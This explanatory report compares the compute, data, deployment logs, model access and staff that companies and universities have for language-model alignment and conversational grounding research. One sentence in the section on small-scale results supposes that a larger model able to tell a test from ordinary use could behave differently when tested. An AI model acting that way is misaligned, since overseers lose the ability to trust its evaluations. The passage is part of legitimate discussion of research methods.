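# Resource differences between companies and universities in language-model alignment and grounding research

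## What grounding and alignment research needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Alignment research tries to make such a model behave as its developers, its users or society intend, and tests whether it does. Grounding research, a smaller field with roots in psychology and linguistics, studies whether people and the models they talk to reach mutual understanding. Both fields use computing power ("compute"), training data, records of real conversations, access to models, and skilled staff. Companies have far more of most of these than universities do, so the two cannot study all the same questions.

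Alignment depends on whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These can conflict, as when a user who wants reassurance prefers a flattering answer that the developer, and most other people, would consider a fault. A developer can write down its own intentions and test a model against them. What a user wanted is harder to find out, because somebody has to ask the user or watch what the user does next.

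### Three senses of grounding

Papers on "grounding" often use the word to mean different things. According to *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021), part of the confusion comes from a difference between disciplines. Researchers in language processing usually mean linking words to a knowledge base, an image or discourse, while cognitive scientists mean building shared knowledge between people who are communicating. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five notions of grounding, three of which matter for the question of resources.

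Perceptual grounding links words to what they refer to in images, sound or physical action. Factual grounding ties a model's statements to sources that support them. An early example is MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that searched a store of rules to suggest diagnoses for blood infections; a chatbot that retrieves documents before it answers is a recent one. Conversational grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other, and the bare word "grounding" has this sense below. (Coelho Mollo and Millière's own terms for roughly these three are sensorimotor, epistemic and communicative grounding. Their other two notions, the tie between a word and the thing itself and the tie between one word and another, belong to a philosophical dispute over whether a model's output has meaning without a human reader. One can study whether a chatbot asks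 the right question and leave that dispute open.)

The three senses of grounding require different material. Work on perceptual grounding uses images with captions or recordings of physical action. Work on factual grounding uses documents and questions with checkable answers. A university group can assemble a fair amount of both kinds without running a product. Work on conversational grounding needs people who are actively pursuing goals of their own.

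Suppose a user types, "I'm giving a talk on Thursday, can you help?" and the assistant returns twelve paragraphs on slide design, posture and nerves. The user replies, "No, the talk is finished. I need it cut from twenty minutes to ten." The assistant's answer didn't address what the user wanted, but it would pass a test of accuracy or safety because nothing in it was false or dangerous.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, would call the twelve paragraphs an overresponse, meaning more than the user reasonably asked for, and the user's correction a repair. The exchange lacks a clarification, such as "Have you written it yet?" In the conversation logs they studied, people asked for or gave clarifications about three times as often as the models did. A wasted minute over a talk is a small loss, but the stakes are higher in mental-health support.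 Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, note that a professional who sees a sign of suicidal thoughts asks questions to assess the risk, and that skipping those questions can put someone in hospital unnecessarily.

### Clark's account of common ground

Much of this research starts from the work of the Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark. Clark describes common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that a group of people believe they share. Philosophers of language had applied the idea mainly to what speakers presuppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* quotes Clark's broader claim that people need common ground for everything they do with others.

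Sharing a belief takes more than each person holding it. In his 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark imagines two people, Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, believe that the other expects it, believe that the other believes they both expect it, and so on. Listing these beliefs separately for a group of *n* people takes *n* statements at the first level, *n*² at the second and *n*³ at the third. Four levels take 30 statements for two people and more than 11,000 for ten. Clark concludes that nobody keeps common ground in mind in this form. He finds more plausible the philosopher David Lewis's view that common ground rests on a piece of evidence, such as a spoken agreement, that everyone has and that indicates to each person both that the others have it and that the meeting is on.

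People in conversation have to keep giving each other evidence that they have understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare talking to playing a piano duet, where the players must agree on the piece and keep adjusting to each other's timing. In a real exchange they describe, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers, "have a car?", and says no only after he says yeah. On their analysis, he did not succeed in asking her the question just by uttering it the first time. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence may be an "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that fits. The two stop when they both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a threshold called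 the grounding criterion.

This is why Clark treats conversation as joint work, in which neither party can complete a contribution alone. People try to keep down the total effort that both spend between the start of a contribution and its acceptance, so a speaker may offer a rough phrase and let the listener help fix it. Asking "Have you written it yet?" takes far less joint effort than twelve paragraphs and a correction. But a model that always asked would also do badly, and Shaikh and colleagues point out that it would be irritating. Researchers need to find out when a question is worth the interruption, which depends on what users meant and how much they mind being asked.

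Clark doubts how far a chatbot can be a partner in this. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he argues that chatbots have no personal history to share with anyone and belong to no profession or town, and that people manage by pretending they are talking to an unusual kind of agent. If a product kept notes from earlier sessions, the company running it would hold some record of shared events.

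On Clark's account, a researcher cannot tell from a question and answer alone whether grounding succeeded. The evidence is in the user's next message, or the lack of one. Shaikh and colleagues count a "restart" when a user abandons a session and begins again with a version of the same request within half an hour. Researchers can detect restarts only in records that link sessions to the same person.

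### How a chat model is made and used

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in that text, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. The models' pre-training mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Pre-training also takes a great deal of compute, and the leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for it. Some developers own the chips and others rent them. Much of the raw text is on the public web, but most companies do not publish the filtered corpora they make from it.

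Alignment work can start during pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic documents to the pre-training data, and reports that this gives later alignment training a better starting point with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A group cannot repeat such an experiment with a finished model it has downloaded, because it would have to control the training data and train its own model, even if only a small one.

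A pre-trained model continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Developers therefore train it on demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good answers. Bengio and colleagues describe this later stage, called post-training, as highly labour-intensive, though less so as developers use other models to generate more of the examples. Generating examples this way replaces the need for writers with a need for compute and a strong model to imitate. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo team produced synthetic examples on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. On a smaller scale, this is probably the easiest step for universities to carry out. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system, although this method depends on someone else having built that system.

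The next stage is training on preferences or rewards. People or other models judge which of two answers is better. In one common method, developers use these judgements to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the chat model to produce answers with high scores. In another, direct preference optimisation, they train the chat model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can often do without judges because a program can check the result.

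Only the user can say whether an answer fits what they meant, but developers often rely on raters who did not make the request. A rater who sees only a single turn may well prefer the fuller reply. Shaikh and colleagues note that critics fault reward models for favouring length, and the earlier Stanford study found that training on current preference data made clarifying and follow-up questions rarer. If that result holds for newer models, alignment training itself causes part of the grounding problem, and researchers need to change the preference data and train again to study it.

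This stage requires judgments, compute and staff time. Large companies can commission judgments in bulk, while university groups mostly reuse published collections. Staff time is easy to overlook. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings because the theory, particularly for reinforcement learning, gives too little guidance on which settings to choose.

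At release, the developer combines the model with an interface, content filters and tools to form a system. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system people open in a browser. Running a system takes engineers, more compute, and users with a reason to come back. The developer also decides at release whether outsiders can download the parameters, as with an open-weight model, or only send requests to the company's servers and read the replies.

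The operator of a language-model service gets a log of every conversation. It can also record ratings, retries and abandoned sessions, or show two groups of users different versions and compare the results. Universities can collect logs too, but they have to attract users first. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, offered users free access to the models in exchange for consent to record their conversations.

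The operator of a language model can use what it learns from users to train the model further. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers analyse user feedback and often keep fine-tuning a released model, so improvements accumulate without pre-training the model again. A company with a popular product therefore collects evidence about misunderstanding through its ordinary business. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much that evidence improves later models, because the developers of the most advanced systems disclose little about how they train them.

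### Who does the research

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and sell products built on them. Other companies build services on those models, supply chips and cloud computing, or run their own research laboratories, as Microsoft does. Universities train most of the researchers and publish openly, but usually have small compute budgets. Nonprofit laboratories include the Allen Institute for AI, which trains models and gives away their data and code. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for the state, and national laboratories operate supercomputers such as Frontier.

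The papers do not divide neatly between industry and academia. The first author of *Navigating Rifts* was at Stanford and did the research during an internship at Microsoft, with four co-authors from Microsoft Research. Through the internship, the team could analyse logs from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service with millions of users. Two years earlier, the same first author had worked on the same problem with a team entirely from Stanford, which used existing dialogues between humans and had a model generate replies at chosen points.

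Companies also differ in which resources they hold. OpenAI trained the models behind Bing Chat, while Microsoft ran the service and held the conversation logs. A small firm whose customer-service bot runs on another company's model may own thousands of revealing logs but have no way to retrain the model. The nonprofit side is just as mixed. *Olmo 3* lists authors from seven universities, many of whom also hold a post at the Allen Institute.

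Fellowship programmes also move resources to people outside the companies. MATS places early-career researchers with experienced mentors for some months, and a number of those mentors work at AI companies. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which provides a stipend and compute. In arrangements like these, the company sets the terms, access usually lasts for a fixed period, and interns who return to their universities do not normally take the logs with them.

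To assess a research group, it helps to ask which resources it can get and for how long. Each of the five resources below limits a different kind of research question.

| Resource | Who usually holds most of it | A question that is hard to answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Frontier developers and cloud companies | Does a change to pre-training still affect behaviour after all the later training? |
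| Training data | Developers, for filtered corpora and commissioned judgments | Which examples taught a model to answer at length when it could have asked? |
| Deployment feedback | The operator of the product | When do real users have to correct an assistant, and does a new version reduce the corrections? |
| Model access | The developer's own staff | Which internal computations produce a behaviour, and at what point in training did it appear? |
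| Staff and money | Frontier developers | Does a result hold across repeated training runs, several models and many languages? |

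## Compute and what it allows

Compute is the easiest of the five resources to measure, because chip makers publish how fast their chips run and analysts can find data centres in satellite images. The largest company sites have roughly a hundred to a thousand times the capacity of the best university clusters. So no university can train a frontier model, but most experiments on finished models need only a few chips.

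### The size of the gap

Companies released 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. Academic groups released one alone and five jointly with companies, and two came from other kinds of organisation. A model counts as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. Stanford HAI warns that it selects the models manually and that the list is not a census. The count is good evidence about who builds prominent models but weak evidence about who does research, because a small model that a university trains for one experiment would rarely qualify.

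Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines the unit as the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 site in Memphis alone has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, and Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them. The largest site by electrical power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2.

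These are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, expects about 80% of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates also go out of date quickly because the record for a single site, by Epoch AI's count, has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The best university clusters have between a few hundred and a few thousand GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used for most AI training). Harvard's has 1,144, and the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* describes it as one of the largest in academia. By the institute's breakdown, about 70% are H100s or H200s, and the rest are A100s, an older type, and RTX PRO 6000s. The University of Florida (2025) installed 504 B200s, a newer chip with somewhat more than twice the H100's peak speed, so its machine is probably about as powerful as Harvard's.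 UT Austin announced a total of more than 5,000 GPUs in *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025) and said it would reserve more than 1,000 of the new GPUs for its own researchers in generative AI.

Even if every Harvard GPU counts as a full H100, Colossus 2 has about 970 times as much capacity. If each of 5,000 Texas GPUs is worth two H100s, the ratio is about 110. Most campuses are much further behind. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), even the most powerful university-owned machines tend to peak at between 0.1 and 10 petaflops, orders of magnitude below national and industrial systems. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Those figures probably refer to 64-bit arithmetic, which chips perform more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic of AI training, so they can't be set directly against Harvard's 1,800 petaflops.)

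The size of a whole machine is a rough guide to how much computing power one researcher can use. Florida's machine had nearly 7,000 users in a year, though many of them presumably didn't need a GPU. A company site also runs many jobs at once, some for paying customers, and companies rarely publish how much of their capacity goes to alignment researchers.

### Estimating a training run

A short formula gives the compute for training a language model:

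C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction: each parameter is multiplied by a number and the result is added to a sum. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes about four. One multiplication and addition finds how the error depends on the parameter, and another finds how it depends on the output of the layer below. The formula omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which becomes considerable in very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters used.

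Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of text:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

An H100 has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a standard server with eight H100s does 3.2 × 10¹⁵ and finishes the run in about 1.84 million seconds, or three weeks.

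A common outside estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same eight chips would need about 5,000 years for a run of that size. Harvard's whole cluster would need about 35 years, again counting every GPU as an H100. Colossus 2 would finish in 13 days if it ran at the same efficiency and did nothing else.

The 7-billion-parameter example assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Developers who want a small model to be as good as possible train it for much longer. Training the same model on a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, about 5.9 trillion tokens, would occupy the eight chips for two and a half years. A university with one server can therefore train a 7-billion-parameter model for an experiment, but not one that competes with the models people download.

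In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) at Brown University measured training speeds on the kind of hardware academics have. They timed a few training steps for several well-known models and used those timings to estimate the length of a full run. They estimated that training Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on about 300 billion tokens, would take 32 days on eight H100s. The formula gives 45 days at the speed assumed above, so that assumption is somewhat cautious. But the 32-day estimate leaves out crashes, restarts and time in the queue.

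With default settings, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model would have taken 41 days to train on four A100s. The Brown team cut this to 18 days by searching through combinations of known techniques, such as splitting the model's state between GPUs or recomputing intermediate results to save memory. That is 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 in the original run. The paper's title comes from comparing hardware prices and training times for the same model. Four H100s cost about $130,000 and take eight days, while two desktop GPUs cost about $4,000 and take 108 days.

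### Experiments on finished models

Alignment researchers mostly start from a model that somebody else pre-trained, and their experiments are far cheaper. The table below gives rough costs for a model with 7 billion parameters. It assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second when training a model or reading text. For writing text, it assumes a tenth of that speed, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip is mostly idle while data arrives from memory. It also assumes a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour.

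| Task | Assumed size | FLOP | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4,100 | $10,000 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.1 | under $1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100,000 pairs of 500-token answers, one pass | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | $10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 512,000 answers of 2,000 tokens | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 140 | $350 |
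| Interpretability | One layer's activity over 1 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 12 | $30 |
| Evaluation | 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | $3 |

Fine-tuning follows the same 6ND compute formula as pre-training, but D, the number of training tokens, is much smaller. Direct preference optimisation adds two operations per parameter and token because it compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate each answer before training on it, and generation takes about 100 of the 140 chip-hours. The rest is spent on training the model and running a reward model of the same size.

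Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model. In the interpretability row's example, the researcher runs the text through the model, records the numbers that one layer produces, and trains a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that breaks those numbers into components that a person may be able to read. This takes little compute, but storing 4,096 numbers for each of a billion tokens takes about 8 terabytes.

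All these figures are for a single run that works the first time, but researchers repeat runs to find good settings, as the Olmo team did, and to see how much the results vary by chance. Fifty runs would cost $500 for the preference experiment and about $17,000 for the reinforcement-learning one.

Compute needs can rise much further when models generate more tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering could realistically use 20,000 tokens per answer, and one reinforcement-learning run would then fill an eight-chip server for a week. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, also use many tokens. An outsider testing a commercial model pays by the token, so 500 tasks of a million tokens each would cost $5,000 at an assumed $10 per million.

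Memory can be a harder limit than speed. Ordinary training keeps about 16 bytes per parameter in memory, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80. Khandelwal and colleagues could not train Pythia-6.9B on a single GPU with any of the methods they tried. Researchers often get around this limit by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters. Just loading a trillion-parameter model's weights in 16-bit form takes 25 H100s, which means four linked servers. In the Brown team's survey, 41% of academics said their cluster could not run a job across several servers.

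The main open question about preference training and conversational grounding is whether better preference data would make models ask more clarifying questions. Compute is a minor obstacle to answering it, because a university would need a few chip-hours per run to test this in a small open-weight model. The university would also need many thousands of judgments from people who can tell when a question is worth asking, and these are much harder to get.

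### What researchers use in practice

Few people had measured how much compute ordinary research projects use before *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many tasks, and language models are the most common kind. The team ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and identified 5,889 about foundation models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract the number and type of GPUs from each paper and to sort the papers by topic, method and stage of development. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

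The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Most projects used between one and eight, and this hardly changed over the three years, although papers on foundation models rose from 2% to 35% of all accepted papers. Work on pre-training, about 13% of the sample, used significantly more GPUs than work on post-training or on running finished models. GPU use did not differ significantly between any other groups of papers, including those with academic and those with industrial senior authors. Papers that used more GPUs received only modestly more citations. At the one conference that publishes its rejected papers, accepted papers used more GPUs on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

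Missing data are a serious problem for these results. Only 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs. Of the 312 papers in the survey, authors could supply the number for 288, two human readers found it in 172, and GPT-4o mini found it in 116, so the program missed about a third of the numbers given in the papers. In the 140 cases where Hao and colleagues had figures from both the paper and its author, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than the paper did and 15% reported fewer. Some explained that they had run experiments that were not included in the paper. The true median is therefore probably above four, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that this research uses a small number of chips.

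The finding about industry and academia is weaker. Only a sixth of the papers disclose their hardware, so the test could easily miss a difference if companies don't report their largest experiments. Google publishes more of these papers than any other organisation and trains largely on its own TPU chips, which a GPU count excludes. The survey has too few industry responses to resolve this, with 36 from industrial first authors and 267 from academic ones. The team also assigned each paper to its senior author's first institution, so a Stanford student's project on Microsoft's logs would count as either academic or industrial, but not both.

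A count of GPUs also doesn't distinguish an old desktop chip from an H200, or measure how long either ran. When Hao and colleagues measured processing speed instead, they found that industrial institutions dominated the top of the range, which they describe as a growing resource gap. The study covers only published work, so it misses most frontier training runs and the projects that students give up for lack of chips. Despite these limits, it shows that most published research on foundation models uses few GPUs, wherever the senior author works.

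Earlier studies seem to disagree about the gap, partly because they measured different things. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States in the spring and summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It found no significant difference between industry and academia in the GPU-hours used for each respondent's most compute-intensive project of the past five years. Academics had spent less money and more often said that their needs had outgrown their access. About half of all respondents said they would first hire people if their budget doubled, and a fifth said they would first buy compute.

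Gelles and colleagues concluded that talent and data held back most researchers more than compute did. Their survey covered robotics and computer vision as well as language, but the 533 respondents were fewer than 2% of the contact list. The team also notes that academics may have been using slower GPUs for the same number of hours. Researchers also choose projects that suit their machines. The academics who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and their work most resembled the training of today's language models.

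*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found a wide gap because it looked at the largest projects. Among the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute in each period, the share made by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, companies working alone released 16 of the 23 new models with more than a billion parameters, and universities working alone released one. In 2,333 papers from a leading conference in 2021, groups with an industrial author reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did, and about 30% of industrial teams had better hardware than the best academic team.

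That last comparison used averages, which explains much of the disagreement. In the data Hao and colleagues collected, the median project uses 4 GPUs but the mean is 46, because a few projects use enormous numbers. Typical projects in industry and academia can use similar numbers of GPUs, even though nearly all of the enormous projects belong to companies. Besiroglu and colleagues also list causes of the gap that buying chips would not remove. For instance, large clusters need specialist engineers to run them, and doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams.

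Universities also differ among themselves. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence at the main AI conferences after 2012, when deep learning took off. They attributed other universities' lag to a lack of compute.

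For the Brown survey, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 what hardware they could use for one experiment. They could usually use one to eight GPUs for days, or for weeks at better-equipped institutions. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud compute, and some waited two or three days for a turn on their university's machines. One professor's college had no cluster, only four GPUs in a desktop computer. Only 17% were pre-training models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and most respondents said they would run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware. The percentages are rough because the team surveyed only 50 people, recruited by word of mouth and social media. But the range of hardware matches what published papers report, probably because researchers plan papers their machines can run.

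### When small-scale results carry over

If most academic research uses small models, its value for alignment depends partly on whether the results hold for large ones. In reviewer instructions reproduced by Hao and colleagues, the organisers of the Conference on Language Modeling ask reviewers to remember that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute. The organisers admit that some small-scale results will fail at a larger scale, but argue that the ones that hold would never be published if the conference didn't accept that risk.

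Direct preference optimisation worked on models much larger than those it was first tested on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in 2023 and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The following year Meta used it to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. Meta's engineers had also tried reinforcement learning, and reported that the Stanford method took less compute and worked better. The method relies on a mathematical relation between a model's probabilities and the reward it is learning. This relation doesn't depend on the model's size, which gave some reason to expect the method to work on larger models but didn't guarantee that it would.

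Results from small models can be misleading about how alignment training affects a model's other abilities. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used human preferences to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. After this training, the smaller models did worse on a wide range of standard tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when they had to answer without worked examples. A laboratory that could train only the smaller models would have concluded that alignment training makes models less capable, which was not true of the larger models that people were going to use.

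A small-scale result is safer to rely on when the effect changes smoothly across several model sizes and doesn't depend on an ability that small models lack. A model that can't tell a test from ordinary use won't behave differently when it is being tested, so its good behaviour is no evidence about a larger model that can. To tell these situations apart, a group has to repeat the experiment at several sizes and look at the trend.

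Experiments that compare finished models of different sizes have become affordable because developers release open-weight models in families. A university with an eight-GPU server could now repeat the comparison between small and large models that needed a company's resources in 2022. Experiments on pre-training take more compute. By Khandelwal and colleagues' timings for eight H100s, training Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters takes 23 days in total. Comparing two mixtures of training text doubles that time, and adding the 6.9-billion-parameter model for each mixture brings it to almost four months.

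Controlled comparisons of this kind can correct mistakes that large developers leave uncorrected. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021 to link images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training method, which matched each picture to its caption. Three years later, more careful experiments showed that they had given the method too much credit. But university researchers can't run such comparisons on behaviour that appears only in models too large for them to pre-train.

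## Training text and paid human judgments

A university can run preference training on a small model for a few dollars, but it first needs preference judgments. In pre-training, the obstacle is getting the chips, since most of the text is free to download. Companies have better access to both text and judgments, but their lead is larger in judgments, which people or models have to produce.

### Text for pre-training

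Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies web pages and lets anyone download them. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, while a typical training set has between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. A university therefore starts with more raw text than it could train on. But it doesn't have the text that companies add from their own crawlers and archives, or the staff to filter everything. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so outsiders can't measure how much text the companies add.

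Open corpora differ in what other people may do with them. *Dynaword* (2025) uses three tiers: others can rebuild a "replicable" dataset, download an "open access" one, and share and modify an "openly licensed" one. Many well-known web corpora don't reach the third tier. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) explains that the licence on a corpus such as FineWeb covers the collection, while the author of each page keeps the copyright in that page. An older corpus, the Pile, included a set of pirated books and went offline after takedown demands. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so anyone repeating their training now needs a copy of the withdrawn dataset.

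Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from text that is in the public domain or that its owners let anyone use for any purpose. It holds 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and code. The team left out sources where somebody other than the copyright holder might have attached the licence. It also left out text written by language models, because it is legally unclear what licence such text can carry. To test the corpus, the team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar compute budgets. Openly licensed text is therefore good enough for controlled experiments, but those Llama models date from 2023, and nobody has shown that such text is enough for a frontier model.

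The Common Pile also contains material useful for research on conversational grounding, including public discussions from Stack Exchange and GitHub and logs of Ubuntu's chat channels since 2004. In those channels, people ask for help with computer problems, and the helpers often have to ask questions back. A university could vary the amount of this dialogue in a small model's pre-training data and test whether the model later generates more questions.

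Open text is much scarcer outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed German collection, which has 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. That is just enough for the 7-billion-parameter training run whose cost was estimated earlier, and less than 3% of the size of Olmo 3's pre-training mix.

### Licensing deals

Companies can buy text that they cannot or will not take from the web. In May 2025 the *New York Times* agreed to let Amazon train on its articles. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* cites a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta would pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. One year at the maximum fee would pay for 5,000 of the $10,000 pre-training runs in the cost table above. The *New York Times* has also joined a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licensing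 deals (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

Less of this money seems to go to training text than before. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged the deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them. Digiday likewise reports that the value now lies in letting a system fetch articles while it answers a question, a form of factual grounding. The terms are often secret. TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* notes that CNN did not disclose the price of its October 2026 deal with Google or whether the deal covers training.

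A well-funded university could buy some of the same material. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Reuters opens 39 years of news archives to AI buyers on Snowflake* that Reuters now sells access to its archive back to 1987 through an online data marketplace. But such a licence seldom lets the buyer republish the text, so other researchers would have to buy their own licence to check the results. News archives probably matter little for most alignment experiments, but more for research on whether a model reports its sources accurately.

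### Crawler restrictions

Website owners can ask crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The file can't distinguish commercial from academic use of the same crawl, so, as *terms.txt* (2026) points out, publishers who want to stop commercial crawlers block research crawlers too. Between April 2023 and April 2024, these restrictions grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the tokens in widely used web corpora, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

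More recent figures look lower because they count sites rather than tokens. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. His count treats a small shop's site the same as a national newspaper's, and large, professionally managed sites opt out more often. The count is also somewhat too low because he took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which misses sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, where he could compare his list with the full domain registry, the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. The signals also don't always reflect a decision by the site's owner, since software platforms and hosting companies had set 78% of the Czech opt-outs by default.

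Crawler restrictions reduce access to reputable news more than to misinformation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A company can regain access by paying for a license. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes news sites that block the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner has a licensing agreement. A university that depends on Common Crawl gets no such exception, although older releases still contain many pages collected before the blocks.

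European law partly favours universities in access to training text. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect machine-readable opt-outs, and robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research. A German university may therefore be able to analyse pages that a company must not use, but it can't necessarily republish them in an open corpus.

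### Copyright and ethics review

In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as fair use, a copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. No court had settled this for generative AI by 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that the company had bought, but downloading copies from pirate sites was not. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that such copying would often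 be illegal.

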